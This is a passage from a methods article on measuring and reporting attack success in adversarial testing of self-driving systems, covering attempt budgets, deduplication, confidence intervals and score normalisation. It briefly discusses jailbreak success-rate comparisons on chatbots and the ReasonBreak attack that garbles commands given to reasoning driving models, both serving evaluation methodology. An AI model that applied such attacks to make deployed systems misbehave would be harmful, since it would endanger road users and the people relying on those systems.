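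*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. Its main example is a published comparison of methods for making chatbots give harmful answers, which reported 89% success for a new method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 tries per request, but the older one was judged on a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests to one model 50 times each, 83% succeeded at least once. In a driving test, the baseline therefore needs as many runs as the attack.

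A single study can also use two definitions of success. *ReasonBreak* garbles the text commands given to two NVIDIA driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a path. In its open-loop tests, an attack counts as successful if any of several garbled versions works. In its closed-loop tests, the model receives one random version at each step. The table gives the results for the older model, Alpamayo 1.

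| Test | Reasoning changed, best result | Path changed |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop, any of several tries | 89% | 34% |
| Closed loop, one try per step | 62% | 72% |

In closed loop, the path is easier to change than the reasoning, although the abstract makes the reasoning look like the easier target by citing the 89% next to the 72%. The number of tries is one reason for the reversal, but the two tests also measure path errors differently, and small errors can build up in closed loop.

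The search budget also needs a common unit. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) cites 19 violations in 360 minutes for DriveFuzz, or about one per 19 minutes, and 50 failures in 1,000 simulations for AV-Fuzzer, or one per 20 simulations. AV-Fuzzer finds failures faster only if its simulations take less than 57 seconds on average, so a report should give both the number of runs and the total hours.

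The test budget should also include the executions used to train an adversary. Humeniuk and colleagues allowed every method 4,000 test executions, of which their own method used 3,000 to train the adversary and 1,000 to search for further starting conditions. They repeated each evaluation at least ten times.

### Overlapping labels, repeated failures and severity

*Bug2Scenario* (2026) used DriveFuzz for 1,000 runs, and 169 of them triggered at least one failure check. Because one run can break several rules, those 169 runs had 259 labels: 150 for running a red light, 76 for leaving the lane, 23 for a collision and 10 for getting stuck. The failure rate was 16.9%, but the collision rate was 2.3%. In a manual check, 13 runs had labels that didn't match the tool's records, and 19 were marked as uncertain.

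Labelling errors can also distort a comparison between vehicles. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

share of real successes detected × true rate + share of false alarms × (1 − true rate).

Suppose two vehicles each crash in 30% of scenarios, but one tends to hit obstacles squarely and the other to graze them. For pedestrians in CARLA, Fu and colleagues found miss rates of 2.8% when driving straight on and 40.4% at the sharpest angle. With those miss rates and no false alarms, the measured crash rates would be 29% and 18%.

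The opposite problem occurs when one failure turns up in many runs. Li, Sifakis and colleagues describe an evaluation of 52 scenarios in which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that did not affect how the tested vehicle should drive.

Humeniuk and colleagues removed duplicate crashes in two stages. They represented each crash as 24 numbers, giving the relative positions and speeds of the two cars over the last eight steps, and treated crashes with very similar numbers as duplicates. They set the similarity threshold using about 100 scenarios they had sorted by hand. This left roughly 200 failures per driving system.

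They then translated each failure into a sequence of events, such as a cut-in, braking and a collision, and grouped sequences that differed by only a few events. The 200 failures fell into about 12 patterns, much as ACERO's 341 violations fell into 28 clusters. Which method looks better can depend on which count is used. On one driving system, their genetic search found 31% more failures than a random search over the same starting conditions, but the difference in the number of patterns was not statistically significant.

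Removing repeats only from the successes makes the success rate too low. If the 30 avoidable crashes in the example fall into 12 types, 12 of 180 is not a meaningful rate, because the other 150 runs contain repeats too. The tester should either remove near-identical scenarios before running them or report "30 of 180 runs, 12 types".

Severity scores should also be reported with the number of failures. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) calculates severity only over the runs that break a requirement. This kind of average can rise when the vehicle improves. If 20 of 30 crashes happen at 2 m/s and 10 at 8 m/s, the average impact speed is 4 m/s. A repair that prevents all the 2 m/s crashes raises the average to 8 m/s. Listing the number of crashes in each speed range avoids this problem.

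### The margin of error

A sample of 180 scenarios leaves some uncertainty about the true rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express it:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of eligible runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 30 of 180, it runs from about 12% to 23%. Unlike the simplest textbook formula, it also gives a sensible answer when no attack succeeds. For 0 of 180, it runs from 0% to 2.1%.

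The interval covers only the chance variation in which scenarios were sampled. It assumes that the tester drew them independently from a larger set, so it is too narrow if many of them share a source. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, can produce several scenarios from one recorded scene. The interval also doesn't account for the choice of criterion; changing the criterion lowered the rate from 37% to 17% in the example.

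Comparing two attacks on the same scenarios requires counting the scenarios in which only one attack succeeds. Suppose a second attack succeeds in 40 of the 180, with an interval from 17% to 29%. The difference between the attacks may be more than chance even though this interval overlaps the first attack's. If both attacks succeed in 25 scenarios, the second succeeds alone in 15 and the first alone in 5. If the attacks were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. Readers need the results for each scenario to calculate this.

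### Two search methods, seven rankings

Chang and colleagues report enough figures to compare two attack search methods on several measures. Soft actor-critic is a reinforcement learning method, and cross-entropy search repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the settings that have worked best. Both used the two-part success formula from D4. The "platoon" task is the single lane, and the other is the multi-lane highway. The hourly figures below are calculated from the two rows above them.

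| Measure | Platoon, cross-entropy | Platoon, reinforcement learning | Multi-lane, cross-entropy | Multi-lane, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes per 1,000 samples | 528 | 104 | 118 | 155 |
| Seconds per simulation | 3.6 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Successes per hour | 528 | 51 | 193 | 77 |
| Discrepancy (lower is better) | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.147 |
| Dispersion (lower is better) | 0.954 | 0.903 | 0.852 | 0.830 |
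| Risk (higher is better) | 0.174 | 0.113 | 0.233 | 0.402 |
| Divergence from normal driving (lower is better) | 1.067 | 0.883 | 0.087 | 0.009 |

The cross-entropy method and the reinforcement learner each find more successes per sample on one of the two tasks. Cross-entropy finds more per hour on both, including 2.5 times as many on the multi-lane highway. The paper doesn't report the reinforcement learner's training time, so the real gap may be larger.

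Discrepancy measures how unevenly the successes are spread over features such as which cars crashed, and dispersion measures the size of the gaps between successes. In the platoon task, reinforcement learning covers the possibilities slightly better with a fifth as many successes. On the multi-lane highway, it does better on dispersion but worse on discrepancy. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning does slightly better on coverage, but it cites only the platoon figures for this.

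The risk score combines the distance between the victims, their braking and their speed at the collision. The same method ranks first on this score and on successes per sample. The last row is the least reliable. In the platoon task, its standard deviations are 0.767 and 0.614, several times the difference between the methods. The average of 0.009 has a standard deviation of 0.171 over four repetitions. A true divergence of this kind can't be negative, and four non-negative numbers that average 0.009 can't have a standard deviation above 0.018, so either the estimate sometimes drops below zero or one of the figures is wrong. The paper's statement that reinforcement learning finds more realistic attacks therefore has weak support.

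Cross-entropy is the better choice for a tester who wants as many multi-lane failures as possible by the next morning. If each failure takes an engineer an hour to examine, the number found overnight matters much less, and reinforcement learning's higher risk score is a reason to prefer it.

### When a combined score depends on the competition

It is tempting to merge such measures into one score. Li, Liang and colleagues do this for CCFM with a "criticality score":

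½ × [(collision rate × type match) / highest such product + impact speed / highest impact speed].

Type match is the share of collisions that are of the requested type, such as a side collision. A method with no reported type match is given a value of 1. "Highest" means the highest among the methods in the same table, so the score depends on which other methods are in the table.

The same CCFM result (46.4% collision rate, 84.3% type match and 2.8 m/s impact speed) appears in four of the paper's tables, with scores of 1.00, 0.82, 0.96 and 1.00. The paper marks the scores as relative to each table, so a score quoted without its table has no fixed meaning.

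The published scores don't all follow the formula either. For SAFE-SIM, an earlier generator with a 25.8% collision rate and an impact speed of 0.8 m/s, the formula gives 0.47, but the main comparison lists 0.42, which is the result without type match. The comparison with soft guidance also omits type match, while the two other tables include it. In the main comparison, the omission lowers the scores of CCFM's competitors but doesn't change their order.

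Adding a method can change the ranking. The next table shows the four methods from the main comparison, scored without type match, and an invented fifth method whose crashes are rare but happen at high speed.

| Method | Collision rate | Impact speed | Score among four | Score among five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFM | 46.4% | 2.8 m/s | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| STRIVE | 20.8% | 1.9 m/s | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| SAFE-SIM | 25.8% | 0.8 m/s | 0.42 | 0.31 |
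| CCDiff | 4.0% | 0.3 m/s | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Invented method | 5.0% | 12 m/s | – | 0.55 |

STRIVE ranks clearly ahead of SAFE-SIM when four methods are compared, but slightly behind it when a fifth is added, although the results for both are unchanged. The fifth method raises the maximum impact speed to 12 m/s, which shrinks STRIVE's advantage in impact speed, so SAFE-SIM's higher collision rate now decides the order.

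Dividing by fixed values, such as 100% and 10 m/s, would keep existing scores the same when someone adds a method. Those values still determine how much a crash counts relative to a faster impact, so the raw figures should appear beside the score.

Diversity scores can have the same weakness. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026) is a contest between tools that test an in-car assistant based on a language model. It pools the failures from all tools and sorts them into groups. Each tool's coverage depends on how many groups it reaches, so a tool that finds a new kind of failure can lower the coverage of the others. The organisers left the raw number of failures out of the ranking because they saw no objective way to normalise it. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (2025), on choosing tests for self-driving cars, separately measured simulation time per fault, the share of selected tests that failed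 and the variety of road shapes.

### A reporting checklist

Cui and colleagues recommend reporting coverage, validity and budget together instead of a raw count of failures. They also calculate precision, the number of valid failures divided by the total number of valid failures and invalid runs. The example has 42 valid crashes and 24 runs in which the adversary left the road, so the precision is 42/66, or 64%. The checklist below includes these items and those a reader needs to recalculate the rate.

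| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The exact rule with every threshold, and the settings of the reference driver |
| Scenarios | Their source, their number before any exclusions, and which ones share a recording |
| Baseline | The number of runs per scenario without the attack, and their outcomes |
| Attempts | The number of tries per scenario, and how many must succeed |
| Budget | Runs and hours, including training and tuning |
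| Exclusions | The number for each reason, separately for crashes and safe runs |
| Events | Each kind of failure separately, and how many runs had more than one |
| Repeats | The similarity rule and the number of failure types |
| Severity | The number of crashes in each range of impact speed |
| Uncertainty | The interval and its method, and the spread between repeated searches |

The totals should also show how the categories overlap. Seven counts are enough for the 200 scenarios, including the count of safe runs in which the adversary left the road (ten).

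| Without the attack | With the attack | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Crash | 18 |
| Crash | No crash | 2 |
| No crash | No crash, adversary on the road | 114 |
| No crash | No crash, adversary off the road | 10 |
| No crash | Crash, adversary off the road | 14 |
| No crash | Crash, unavoidable for the reference driver | 12 |
| No crash | Crash, avoidable for the reference driver | 30 |

A reader who thinks off-road attacks shouldn't count as tests can exclude them, which leaves 42 successes (12 + 30) in 156 eligible runs (114 + 12 + 30), a success rate of 27%.

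The tester should publish a file with one line per run, because totals alone don't let readers apply a different threshold. Each line should give the scenario, the random seed, the time and speed of first contact, the adversary's deepest departure from the road before contact, and the reference driver's margin. Readers who prefer a road-edge tolerance of 0.5 m to one of 0.3 m, or a reference driver who needs another metre of margin, can then recount the successes without running any simulations. Changing the reference driver's reaction time or braking rate also requires the recorded paths, because the margin must be recalculated.
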